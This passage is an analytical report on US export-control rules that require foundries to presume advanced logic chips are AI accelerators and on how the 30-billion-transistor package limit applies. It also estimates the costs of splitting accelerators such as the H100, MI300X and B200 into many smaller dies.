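BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule, which it published on January 16, 2025. Companies had to comply from January 31. Under Red Flag 19, a foundry could ship an order unless it saw a reason for concern. The new rule requires a foundry or packaging company that wants to export advanced logic to presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, unless it has one of a few specified kinds of evidence.

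The presumption covers all advanced logic, meaning chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry can verify this on its own, but the category is so broad that phone processors, network switches and car dashboard chips made this way all start out as presumed AI accelerators.

The foundry must also presume that the designer intends the chip for data centres. Otherwise a customer could claim the exemption for non-data-centre chips by calling a small die a games processor.

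Only foundries and packaging companies have to make this presumption. A designer that resells its finished chips classifies them by TPP and performance density, as usual. The presumption also doesn't cover computers and circuit boards that contain chips. BIS expected it to matter mainly when a foundry ships chips to a designer or a packaging company.

The rule originally required a licence to send a presumed chip to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over chips made in Taiwan or South Korea because their makers use American technology, so even a shipment between two Taiwanese companies could need an American licence. A drafting mistake nearly undid this, because the table of licence requirements that BIS printed in January covered everything in 3A090 "except 3A090.a", the one category the rule was about. BIS corrected the table in February 2025 and estimated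 in the same document that the rule would produce 375 more licence applications a year. That is a small number when TSMC alone makes more than 12,000 products, so BIS evidently expected foundries to overcome the presumption for nearly everything they ship.

A foundry can know what a die will become by getting a statement from a designer that BIS trusts, packaging the chip itself, or sending it to a packaging company that BIS has approved.

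### Statements from trusted designers

A foundry may accept a data sheet, or another statement of TPP and performance density, from an "approved" or "authorized" designer. If the figures put the chip outside 3A090.a, the presumption that it is covered no longer applies. Nobody has to count the chip's transistors, and it may have any number of them.

Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted by name. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek, Boeing, and the payments company Block. Others can apply, but must agree to let US officials inspect their sites. BIS will not consider a company if it or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS reasons that such companies could come under heavy pressure to give foundries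 false information.

Authorized status is a temporary arrangement for designers that BIS has not vetted. It is open to companies based in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, provided neither they nor their ultimate parents are in Macau or D:5. In return, the designer must give the foundry information about itself and its products, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter along with the quantities sold.

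The report includes a form on which the foundry answers 21 yes-or-no questions about the customer, such as whether it lacks a website, shares senior managers with a firm on a US government screening list, or is paying more than the market price, and whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain counts as a red flag. The form is a sensible way to spot front companies, but none of its questions is about how many dies will share a package.

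At first, every designer that met these conditions had authorized status until April 13, 2026. After that date, a designer would also have to apply for approval, and its authorized status would end 180 days after it applied. In the week before the deadline, BIS moved the date to December 31, 2026. BIS said that companies needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process applications (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026). It expected the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

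The extension favours companies that apply late, because the 180 days run from the date of application. A designer that applies on December 31, 2026 can keep its authorized status until June 29, 2027. Under a literal reading, a designer that applied in June 2026 and is still waiting for an answer will lose its status when the year ends.

This way of overcoming the presumption relies on the designer's word, and BIS tries to make up for that by choosing which designers to believe. Chiplets create a further problem, because the provisions on packaging refer to the "final packaged IC", but the provision on designers' statements refers only to "the IC", a term BIS uses for both bare dies and packages. A designer could submit accurate figures for a 1,000-TPP die without mentioning that eight of them will share a package. BIS would surely object, since it wrote the rule partly to stop this, and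 foundries must still make their own technical checks on approved and authorized designers. But BIS could easily have required figures for the final package, and the rule does not.

### A count of the finished package

Until November 2026, a designer with neither status could overcome the presumption, wherever the designer was based, if a trusted company did the packaging. That company has to attest that the final package contains fewer transistors than a set limit. If the company is the foundry, it must do the packaging outside Macau and Country Group D:5. BIS is most confident when the foundry does the packaging, because the foundry then knows for certain what is in the package.

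If a separate packaging company does the work, it must be on BIS's list of approved firms. The first list had 24 firms, including ASE, Amkor and several companies that also run foundries, such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel. To compile it, BIS looked for firms that already handled advanced logic and were headquartered outside Macau and D:5, then vetted each one. BIS approves companies rather than individual plants, and the rule doesn't restrict where an approved company does the packaging.

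The basic limit is 30 billion transistors per package. BIS added higher limits for later years, but only for packages without high-bandwidth memory. The table gives the limits in billions of transistors.

| Final package | 2025–2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With high-bandwidth memory | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Without high-bandwidth memory | 30 | 35 | no higher limit given | 40 |

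The gap in 2028 looks like an oversight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a limit of 35 billion for exports "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for exports in 2029 or later. It probably meant the 35 billion limit to last until the 40 billion limit began, but on a literal reading, the limit falls back to 30 billion for 2028. BIS left the gap in place when it reprinted the whole entry in February 2025.

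The reprint also repeated a more serious error in the paragraph that sets out what a foundry must presume when it has no statement from an approved designer. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that a die is presumed to be controlled if it is going into a package *exceeding* the limit, but the binding text has "below 30 billion". Under the literal text, a package with 20 billion transistors both triggers the presumption and overcomes it. The rest of the rule makes the intended meaning clear enough, so the error has probably caused more legal confusion than smuggling. The April 2026 amendment changed only the dates and left the error in place.

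A company compares the "aggregated approximated transistor count" with these limits. To get this count, the company estimates the number of transistors on each advanced logic die in the final package and adds up the estimates. "Advanced" has the same meaning as in the presumption, so the count excludes logic dies that use older, planar transistors. It also excludes ordinary memory dies.

Suppose a designer orders dies with 12 billion transistors each. A package with two dies has 24 billion and passes, while a package with four has 48 billion and fails, though it would not raise Red Flag 19. The foundry makes the same die in both cases, so no per-die limit could block one product without blocking the other.

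Counting by package requires someone to know what the package will contain, and a foundry that only makes the dies may not. BIS therefore put the burden on the customer. If neither the foundry nor an approved packaging company can confirm the total, the presumption stands, however small the die is. Without this provision, a designer could evade the count by collecting its dies from the foundry and not disclosing where they were going next. The provision also burdens honest designers, because a small company that puts one modest die in each package but uses an unapproved packaging firm is in the same position as a company that refuses to answer.

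Even a confirmed count can be partly a forecast, because the package doesn't exist yet when the foundry sends the dies to an approved packaging company. The packaging company is describing what it plans to build.

### Estimating the transistors on a die

BIS allows two ways of estimating how many transistors a die has. The simpler one is to multiply the die's area by the transistor density of its process node, meaning the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre:

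approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

If a node can fit 100 million transistors into a square millimetre (an invented figure), a 120 mm² die counts as having 12 billion. The foundry knows the node's density and the die's area, so it can calculate this without opening the customer's design file.

The estimate is usually too high, because real circuits seldom fill a die at the greatest density the process allows. BIS accepts this error because if the estimate is below the limit, the true number will be too. The method is also hard to manipulate, because a designer can lower the estimate only by using a smaller die or a less dense process, not by leaving part of the die empty.

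For close cases, the foundry or packaging company can use standard design-checking software to estimate the transistor count from the design file. For example, two 160 mm² dies made on the same invented node count as 32 billion transistors by area, which puts a package containing both over the limit. If the design file shows only 13 billion on each die, the package has 26 billion and passes.

The more accurate method may not be available, since some contracts forbid the foundry to analyse the design file. A packaging company may not have the file at all, and it can use the simpler method only after the foundry tells it which process each die comes from. An honest customer whose product is close to the limit may therefore have to either let a supplier analyse its design or apply for a licence.

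Both methods estimate how much circuitry is in the package, which is only a rough guide to its speed. Two packages with 29 billion transistors can have very different TPPs if one is mostly arithmetic circuits and the other mostly cache. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit would be an advanced AI chip, but published no calculation to support this.

### The November 2026 rule

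Chinese designers could use the packaging provisions like anyone else for almost two years, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended this on November 19, 2026. Most of the agency's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with data centres abroad that rent out computing power to Chinese companies. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and does not mention foundries.

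According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's part on foundries affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized. It leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a place where the United States requires a licence for advanced AI chips.

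이 (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS has closed both packaging options, the foundry's own and the approved company's, to designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia. The same restriction covers Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added because it sees a higher risk of diversion there.

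These designers can now overcome the presumption only by gaining approved or authorized status. A Chinese company can have neither, so it needs a licence for any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, even one for a television. A Singaporean start-up could still apply for approval under the 2025 criteria if it has no parent in China or another D:5 country. Until it is approved, it faces much the same restrictions as a Chinese company.

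이 describes the target as Chinese-funded companies that set up in South-East Asia, split up their transistor counts to stay below the limit, and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make the chips. The 2025 rule already counted transistors across all the dies in a package, so splitting a processor within one package would not have helped such a company. It would have had to spread the dies over several small packages or get a false count past the packaging firm. BIS could have tried to improve the count, but for designers from the listed countries it chose to go by who owns the company instead.

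The 30-billion-transistor limit still matters to designers elsewhere that have no trusted status. More designers will be in this position after December 31, when those that have not applied for approval lose their authorized status. But BIS rescinded the worldwide licence requirement in the same rule, so the count probably matters to them mainly when a chip is going to a listed country or to a company based in one.

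### TSMC stops shipments

BIS put the rule on public display on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster mentions a 30-day grace period, but only for certain shipments already in transit. Since advanced chips spend months in production, foundries had unfinished orders they might no longer be allowed to ship.

TSMC immediately ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC confirmed only that it would comply with the new regulations as they applied to it. The Financial Times had reported a day earlier that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

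TSMC will generally still make 28 nm and 40 nm chips for these customers, but not if the chips use high-bandwidth memory or need advanced packaging. The presumption does not cover planar logic at 28 nm, so TSMC is considering what its dies will become even on processes where the presumption doesn't require it. TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including when the order comes through a subsidiary or intermediary in Taiwan, the United States, Europe or Japan.

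The pause has also reached products that have little to do with AI. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, says it threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars, many of which use the decade-old 16 nm and 14 nm nodes. InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), summarising a Nikkei Asia report, says that TSMC is also holding back some orders from other countries while it checks them, and that a low transistor count or the absence of high-bandwidth memory no longer guarantees an exemption. In South Korea, 이 reports concern about how the pause will affect Samsung's foundry business and the country's packaging firms, six of which are on the approved list. Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the packaging provisions.

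It is harder to say how much advanced AI silicon was getting through before the change. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until November 19, but Reuters could not verify how they had arranged it. They may have had licences, or someone may have given TSMC or a packaging firm false information. Their packages may also really have contained fewer than 30 billion transistors, in which case the rule worked as written and the limit was high enough to let useful AI chips through.

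## How small would each die have to be?

A designer would have to split Nvidia's H100 into three equal dies to keep each one below 30 billion transistors, but into ten to keep each one below a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,600.

Both numbers come from applying the US limits to single dies, although the law applies them to the finished package. They are still a rough guide to what a foundry would let through if it could assess only the die.

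### One compute die from AMD's MI300X

The MI300X is a good test case because AMD already builds it from small compute dies. AMD's data sheet gives a peak of 2,614.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second, without the shortcut for zeros. The accelerator has 304 compute units running at 2.1 billion cycles per second, and each unit can do 4,096 of these operations per cycle, according to Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026). The product of these three numbers matches AMD's figure. Multiplying the peak, in trillions, by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 20,900, more than four times the main limit of 4,800.

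Each of the eight compute dies contributes an eighth of this, or about 2,600. Patel, Cozma and Wong (2023), in *AMD MI300*, put the die's area at about 115 mm², and AMD's engineers gave 110 mm² at a conference in February 2026. The performance density is therefore 23 or 24, about four times the 3A090.a limit of 5.92. Since the die's TPP is also above 1,600, a foundry that applied the performance limits to single dies would stop it. The bare die's TPP would be slightly higher, about 2,750, because AMD switches off two of its 40 compute units.

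The whole package has a density of only 8.7, because the input/output dies add about 1,480 mm² of logic that does almost none of the arithmetic. The package is still restricted because of its TPP.

A transistor screen gives the opposite result for the compute die. AMD publishes a transistor count only for the whole package, 153 billion, so each compute die could have no more than 19 billion even if the input/output dies had none. Estimating from the die's area gives a similar answer. SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* reports that Apple's A14, a phone processor made on the same TSMC 5 nm process, has 134 million transistors per square millimetre, 78% of the theoretical maximum. A 115 mm² die would have about 15 billion transistors at that density and about 20 billion at the maximum. The true number is probably near 16 billion, so the die would easily pass a 30-billion-transistor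 screen.

The estimate is a range partly because a process has no single transistor density. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* calculates density from two sample circuits, a simple logic gate with 4 transistors in 3 units of width and a flip-flop (which stores one bit) with 32 transistors in 19 units. The flip-flop fits about 26% more transistors into the same width, so the calculated density depends on the assumed mix of circuits, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not specify.

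Estimating by area could even single out the wrong die. A 370 mm² input/output die reaches 30 billion transistors at 81 million per square millimetre, and TSMC's 7 nm family, which includes the 6 nm process, is usually credited with more than 90 million. A foundry using this method would stop the die that mostly holds cache and connections, and pass the one that does the arithmetic. The foundry could correct the mistake by reading the design file, if it were allowed to.

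### Dividing other accelerators into equal dies

The H100 has a single logic die of 814 mm². A footnote in AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* cites Nvidia's figure of 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 and more memory. That gives the H100 a TPP of about 15,830.

For the B200, a Blackwell product with two dies, Del Sozzo and colleagues cite 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with the shortcut for zeros. Without it, the speed is half that, which gives a TPP of 40,000. Nvidia rates some versions 10% slower, which gives a TPP of 36,000.

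AMD's MI355X, released in 2025, has eight compute dies, as does the MI300X. Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI350* lists 10,000 trillion operations per second for both 4-bit and 6-bit numbers. The 6-bit speed gives the higher TPP, about 60,000.

The table gives the scores and the smallest number of equal dies that would keep every die below each limit. Transistor counts are in billions.

| Accelerator | Transistors | TPP | TPP per compute die | Density, compute die | Density, package | Dies to stay under 30 billion transistors | Dies to stay under a TPP of 1,600 |
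|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 15,830 | 15,830 | 19 | 19 | 3 | 10 |
| MI300X | 153 | 20,900 | 2,600 | 23 | 8.7 | 6 | 14 |
| B200 | 208 | 36,000–40,000 | 18,000–20,000 | 22–25 | 22–25 | 7 | 23–26 |
| MI355X | 185 | 60,000 | 7,500 | 68 | below 68 | 7 | 38 |

The MI355X is the most awkward case for a transistor screen. One of its compute dies has a TPP of about 7,500, enough to exceed the main limit by itself at any performance density. But the die is only 110 mm² and can have no more than 23 billion transistors, an eighth of the package's total. In one generation, AMD nearly tripled the die's TPP without making it larger. The area method might still flag it because it is made on a 3 nm process, and a density of 273 million transistors per square millimetre would put the estimate at 30 billion. That density is about 1.6 times the theoretical maximum at 5 nm, roughly the improvement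 TSMC has advertised for 3 nm logic.

Nvidia's H20, designed mainly for export, has the reverse problem. It uses the same Hopper silicon as the H100 but has much less computing power. The performance gaps that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate imply a TPP of about 2,370. On an 814 mm² die, that gives a performance density of 2.9, so the H20 falls just outside 3A090. With 80 billion transistors, it would fail a transistor screen by a wide margin.

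The die counts in the table are minimums, because they assume that a designer can divide the circuits evenly and add nothing. Seven equal B200 dies would have 29.7 billion transistors each, so the circuits needed to link them would probably raise the count to eight dies. The count also depends on which transistors are included. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do nothing in the finished circuit but help keep the surface even during manufacturing. BIS's design-file method counts "active and passive" transistors, which may include dummies that a maker leaves out of its advertised total.

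If the foundry used the area method instead, each chip would have to be split into more dies. At the 5 nm process's theoretical density of about 172 million transistors per square millimetre, the H100 counts as 140 billion transistors and would need five dies, while the B200 would need ten. At that density, the 30-billion-transistor limit is equivalent to about 174 mm² per die, and AMD's compute dies are well below that.

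### What a lower transistor limit would catch

A transistor limit would have to be far below 30 billion to be as strict as a TPP limit of 1,600. The H100 uses about 8 billion transistors for every 1,600 of TPP, and the MI355X uses about 5 billion. The equivalent limit would also have to keep falling as designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor.

Phone chips passed that level years ago. The A14, released in 2020, has 11.8 billion transistors on 88 mm². The MI300X's compute die uses the same process, is only about 30% larger, and probably has 30–35% more transistors. A foundry that knew only the node, area and transistor count would have little reason to suspect one die but not the other.

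Newer consumer processors have more transistors than the MI300X's compute die. Apple's A17 Pro, a phone processor from 2023, has 19 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *US bans sales of 14nm and 16nm chips*, the M4, used in tablets and laptops, has 28 billion, and most processors for personal computers, apart from graphics chips, still have fewer than 30 billion. Some laptop processors have far more, such as Apple's M3 Max, which has 92 billion, more than an H100.

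Even the M4 might fail the existing 30-billion limit if a foundry estimated its transistors by area. Assuming Apple reached 78% of the theoretical density, as it did with the A14, the estimate would be 36 billion. Apple avoids this under the US rule because it is an approved designer, but a screen based only on the die would have no such exception.

A performance limit separates these products much better. Apple rates the M4's neural engine, the part built for AI, at 38 trillion operations per second. If those are 8-bit operations, its TPP is about 300. The graphics circuits add to this, but the total is still far below 1,600. A single MI300X compute die has a TPP of 2,600 with fewer transistors than the M4.

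The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to move in the other direction and exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It argued that such chips were unlikely to be used for AI training and that a significant gap separated BIS's limits from typical commercial chips. The M4 suggests that this gap is small. The first argument holds only if the chips are not combined, since nine dies with 9 billion transistors each have slightly more transistors in total than an H100. The association seems to have anticipated this objection, as it offered to exclude from the exemption chips with high-bandwidth memory "or HBM equivalent capability (e.g., die-to-die connection)". That condition makes the exemption easier to defend, although the transistor limit would still be too low to cover the A14.

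The association also asked BIS to exempt multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. One of its reasons was that the transistor count of each die is fixed once the foundry has cut the wafer, but someone could still combine the dies later. A better reason is that the quantities are small. The association suggested a cap of 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer on each production run. Six hundred MI300X compute dies would be enough for 75 accelerators, which is too few to train a leading model, although a customer could try to book several runs.

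Lowering the limit would also create a problem for international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a secret factory cannot make today's leading AI chips because the plant would be too large and complex to hide. As the limit falls, simpler plants can make chips that matter, and hiding one becomes feasible. They think that tracking chips from known factories would still work at a lower limit, and that hidden computing facilities would become a problem before hidden factories did.

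### Signs of purpose in the die

A foundry that can study the layout has more evidence than area and transistor count. An accelerator's compute die devotes much of its area to multipliers, arranged in repeating blocks. The MI300X has 1,216 "matrix cores", or 152 on each compute die. Multipliers are the most direct evidence of a die's purpose, because a designer cannot reach a high TPP without them. Phone and laptop processors also have multipliers, so an inspector would have to judge how many there are and how fast they work.

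Counting compute units is not enough to judge a die's speed. Between the MI300X and the MI355X, AMD cut the active compute units on each die from 38 to 32 but doubled the number of 8-bit operations each unit does per cycle, so an inspector who compared only the unit counts would have concluded that the newer die was slower.

The circuits a die lacks can be just as informative. A phone processor needs circuits for a camera and a display, and a gaming chip needs circuits for drawing images. Patel and colleagues report that the MI300X's compute die "cannot really do graphics". A die that lacks all these functions is unlikely to be meant for ordinary consumer use, although a scientific processor might lack them too. A designer could add a few small circuits to make a die look like a consumer product, but adding enough to hide the multipliers would waste a lot of silicon.

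A die with circuits for fast die-to-die links will probably share a package with other dies, but that package may not be an AI accelerator. The links between the MI300X's input/output dies use a type of circuit that AMD had already used in a gaming processor. For the MI300A, AMD also adapted a processor die from its desktop and server products by changing a few metal layers and adding pads to bond it to the die below. An inspector would therefore find such links in many harmless products. The absence of these links is stronger evidence that a die isn't intended for a multi-die accelerator, because dies without a fast link make a poor accelerator when packaged together.

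An interface for high-bandwidth memory is rarer and harder to explain in a phone or laptop processor. The MI300X needs 8,192 parallel connections for its eight memory stacks. But AMD puts the memory controllers on the input/output dies, so a foundry that examined only a compute die would not find one. Scheffler and colleagues describe Ogopogo, a research design for 112 mm² compute chiplets on a 7 nm process, in which each chiplet has both memory interfaces and die-to-die links. Checking for a memory interface would therefore identify Ogopogo's compute die but not AMD's, although the two are almost the same size. Finding such an interface also does not prove that a product is for AI, since Intel has sold general-purpose server processors with high-bandwidth memory.

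Laboratories can learn much of this from a finished product. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* identifies the manufacturing nodes and measures the area used for logic, memory, input/output and analogue circuits. By then, the accelerator is already on sale. A foundry with access to the design file could do a similar analysis before production, but the customer would have to disclose any other dies meant for the same package.

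Even then, the layout alone would not determine the TPP, which depends on the clock speed as well as the number of multipliers. The maker can set the clock after the foundry has finished. AMD runs the MI350X at 2,200 MHz and the MI355X at 2,400 MHz. The two have the same number of active compute units, but the MI355X's TPP is 9% higher.

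## What does splitting cost in speed, power and money?

A designer can split an accelerator into two to four dies with little loss of speed, and the savings from making smaller dies often cover the cost of the extra packaging. Beyond about ten dies, packaging losses reduce those savings, and speed depends heavily on how the designer connects the dies. Getting each die below a TPP of 1,600 would take ten dies for an H100, which is near that point, and at least 23 for a B200, which is well past it.

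### Why a link between dies is worse than a wire inside one

Wires inside a die are so fine that thousands can run side by side between neighbouring blocks. A signal leaving the die must pass through a metal contact on its surface, which takes up far more room than a wire. An ordinary package connects its dies through an organic substrate, which is like a small circuit board made of resin and copper. *CLIPGen* (2026), a modelling study of such links, assumes contacts about 113 micrometres apart on an organic substrate and 25 micrometres apart on a silicon interposer. The closer spacing fits about 20 times as many contacts into the same area.

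Silicon bridges and hybrid bonding are two common alternatives to a full interposer. A silicon bridge is a small piece of silicon set into the organic substrate beneath the edges of two dies, so that only the connections between them need fine wiring. *PlaceIT* (2025) notes that links over a bridge still carry less data than wires within a die. Hybrid bonding stacks one die on another and fuses their copper pads without solder.

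The table compares these methods. *Chiplet-Gym* (Mishty and Sadi, 2024) gives the energy figures for hybrid bonding, interposers and bridges. *MCM-GPU* (Arunkumar, Bolotin and colleagues, 2017) gives those for wires within a die and on a circuit board. The figure for organic substrates comes from a prototype described in *Simba* (Shao, Clemons and colleagues, 2019). A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

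| Connection | Contact spacing, micrometres | Contacts per mm² | Energy, pJ per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire within a die | – | – | 0.08 |
| Hybrid bonding (TSMC's SoIC) | 9 | 12,300 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Silicon interposer (TSMC's CoWoS) | 25–40 | 625–1,600 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Silicon bridge (Intel's EMIB) | 45–55 | 330–490 | 0.17–0.7 |
| Organic substrate | 113 | 80 | 0.8–1.75 |
| Circuit board, between packages | – | – | 10 |

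A link's power in watts is its energy per bit times the number of bits it carries per second. The link between Blackwell's two dies carries 10 terabytes, or 80 trillion bits, per second. At 0.5 pJ per bit over an interposer, that takes 40 W when the link is fully busy. Wires within a die would use about 6 W for the same traffic, an organic substrate between 64 and 140 W, and a circuit board 800 W. A B200 is rated at roughly 1,000 W, so the interposer link uses only about 4% of its power, while a circuit board link would use about 80% and leave too little for computation.

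The energy needed to drive a signal through an interposer also rises steeply with distance, because its fine wires have a high resistance. In *CLIPGen*'s model, an organic substrate becomes more efficient than the interposer at about 10 mm, and at 25 mm it uses less than half as much energy. According to *Divide and conquer* (Ibáñez Bolado, Pérez Pavón and colleagues, 2026), one 64-lane connection in the current version of UCIe, an industry standard for die-to-die links, can carry 512 gigabytes per second each way, but only over 2 mm. An organic substrate needs four smaller connections to match that rate, but it can carry the data up to 25 mm.

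A package with many dies uses its best links only between neighbours, and data for a more distant die must pass through the dies in between. A designer can put transistors into the interposer to boost signals along the way, but *FoldedHexaTorus* (2025) warns that this adds cost and can cause heat problems.

Each step also takes time. The sending die has to move the data to its edge and send it over fewer, faster wires, and the receiving die has to unpack it and match it to its own clock. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate 32 clock cycles per step, or 32 billionths of a second at the speed they assume. The wire accounts for very little of this, since *CLIPGen* puts its delay at no more than about 0.2 billionths of a second.

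The circuits at each end of a link take up silicon area that could have held arithmetic units. For one accelerator design on an interposer, *Panel-Scale Reconfigurable Photonic Interconnects for Scalable AI Computation* (2025) estimates that links carrying 13.3 trillion bits per second would occupy 22 mm² and use 18 W. These figures include the connections to memory and to other packages, which any accelerator needs, so splitting accounts for only part of the area and power.

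### What simulations predict

Nvidia was studying the problem years before Blackwell. In 2017, Arunkumar and colleagues, several of them at Nvidia, simulated a GPU with 256 processing cores, twice as many as they thought would fit on one die. They divided it into four modules, each with 64 cores and its own memory, and ran 48 programs on it.

Link speed made a large difference. Programs that use memory heavily ran 12% slower with links carrying 1.5 terabytes per second than with links carrying an ample 6 terabytes per second. They ran 40% slower at 768 gigabytes per second and 57% slower at 384. Programs that mostly do arithmetic slowed down less.

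The researchers then kept the 768-gigabyte-per-second links and reduced the traffic instead. They gave each module a cache for data from other modules, assigned neighbouring pieces of work to the same module, and stored each block of data beside the module that first used it. Traffic between modules fell to a fifth of its previous level, and the four-module GPU performed within 10% of an imaginary single die of the same size. It was also about 45% faster than the largest single die they considered buildable, and 27% faster than separately packaged GPUs with the same total cores and memory speed.

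In October 2026, Ibáñez Bolado and colleagues simulated GPUs split into 4, 16 and 64 dies and compared several ways of connecting them. In a ring, each die connects to two neighbours. In a mesh, the dies form a grid and each connects to the ones beside, above and below it. A torus is a mesh whose opposite edges also connect. In a flattened butterfly, each die has a direct link to every other die in its row and column.

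With four dies, all four networks came close to the speed of a single die. With 16, the ring fell below half that speed, the mesh kept about 80%, and the torus and flattened butterfly matched or beat the single die. With 64, only the flattened butterfly kept up with the single die. The ring dropped below 10% of its speed, and the torus ran at about half in the largest system.

The successful 64-die network would be difficult to build. Each die needs 14 links, and the longest ones pass six other dies. If each die were 10 mm wide, those links would be more than 60 mm long, over twice the 25 mm that UCIe allows on an organic substrate. The study also tests a cheaper version that keeps much of the speed, in which four dies share each connection point. A 16-die mesh is much more practical. Its 24 links would use about 100 W if all of them were busy, assuming 512 gigabytes per second each way and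 0.5 pJ per bit.

The same study reports that single-die designs use between 5 and 250 times as much energy as their split equivalents. This range is a poor guide to real accelerators, because the simulated single die connects its cores through one central switch, whose power demand rises steeply with the number of cores. A designer can avoid such a switch by connecting the cores in a mesh on a single die.

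*Chiplet-Gym* has the most extreme designs. Mishty and Sadi wrote formulas for the speed, energy and cost of an AI accelerator, then used an optimisation program to search for the best combination of dies and packaging within 900 mm² of package area. The search produced a design with 60 dies of 26 mm² each when the limit was 64 dies, and one with 112 dies of 14 mm² each when the limit was 128. Both designs stack the dies in pairs. The 60-die version had 1.52 times the throughput of a single 826 mm² die and used 27% of the energy for the same work.

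As Mishty and Sadi acknowledge, these gains come from stacking, which puts more silicon into the same package area. The 60 dies total 1,560 mm², almost twice the area of the single die, and deliver about a fifth less throughput per square millimetre of silicon. Mishty and Sadi also claim that the single die costs 76 times as much as all 60 small ones, but their own yields do not support this. At yields of 48% for the large die and 97% for the small ones, the foundry would have to process about 1,720 mm² of wafer for each single-die product and 1,610 mm² for each 60-die product, which is 6% less.

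### What working prototypes show

Fewer teams have built and measured such packages. The most finely divided one in this literature is Simba, a 2019 research prototype with 36 dies of 6 mm² each, made on a 16 nm process. The dies form a six-by-six mesh on an organic substrate, and each can exchange up to 100 gigabytes per second with its neighbours. Together they reach 128 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of about 1,000.

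Shao and colleagues measured how Simba ran ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 53 layers, on up to 32 dies. Using more than eight dies didn't make 29 of the layers any faster, and 17 of those ran slower on 32 dies than on eight. The other 24 layers kept getting faster, but the gains shrank past eight dies. One layer took up to 2.5 times as long on four dies far apart in the package as on four adjacent dies. Better placement of work and data recovered up to 16%.

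Simba processed one image at a time, which leaves little work to share among 32 dies, and its links were slow by today's standards. Its results are therefore probably close to a worst case for a modern accelerator.

Occamy, the two-chiplet processor that Scheffler and colleagues built on a 12 nm process, confirms some of the simulators' assumptions. Its link uses 1.6 pJ per bit. Reading a small item from the other chiplet adds 27 cycles and a bulk transfer adds 61, so Arunkumar and colleagues' assumption of 32 cycles was reasonable. But the link carries only 64 billion bits per second, about a thousandth of what Blackwell's carries, even though it takes up 11% of each chiplet. The team estimates that a redesign could carry 16 times as much in the same area.

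Ogopogo, their proposed successor, would use four 112 mm² chiplets made at 7 nm. Its estimated compute density, meaning peak speed divided by the area used for computing, is 24% lower than that of Nvidia's B200, but 19% higher after adjusting for the B200's newer process.

Four such chiplets do not come close to a B200 for AI. The comparison uses 64-bit arithmetic, which matters in scientific computing, but the B200 devotes much of its silicon to the shorter numbers common in AI. Ogopogo's 10.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second amount to a TPP of about 660 for the whole package. Its TPP would be about the same at 8 bits if Ogopogo keeps Occamy's arithmetic units, which handle eight 8-bit numbers in place of one 64-bit number. The B200 has a TPP of at least 36,000 on less than four times the silicon.

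Scheffler and colleagues also describe Ogopogo's links, at 8.4 trillion bits per second, as comparable to the B200's, at 14.4 trillion. But the B200 figure matches its connection to other packages, while the link between the B200's own two dies carries 80 trillion. Ogopogo suggests that small chiplets can hold densely packed arithmetic circuits, but not that they can exchange data as fast as the B200's dies.

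### When packaging losses outweigh the savings

Small dies save money because a defect ruins less silicon, but each extra die is another part the packaging company can attach badly. When a package fails, its good dies are usually lost too. If each attachment succeeds 99% of the time, all ten dies of the divided H100 attach correctly in about 90% of packages, and all 23 dies of the divided B200 in about 79%. The B200 also has eight memory stacks, which raise the number of attachments to 31 and lower the share of good packages to 73%.

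Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, a widely used cost model, calculate this loss as follows:

cost of wasted dies = cost of all dies in the package × (1 ÷ (yⁿ × s) − 1)

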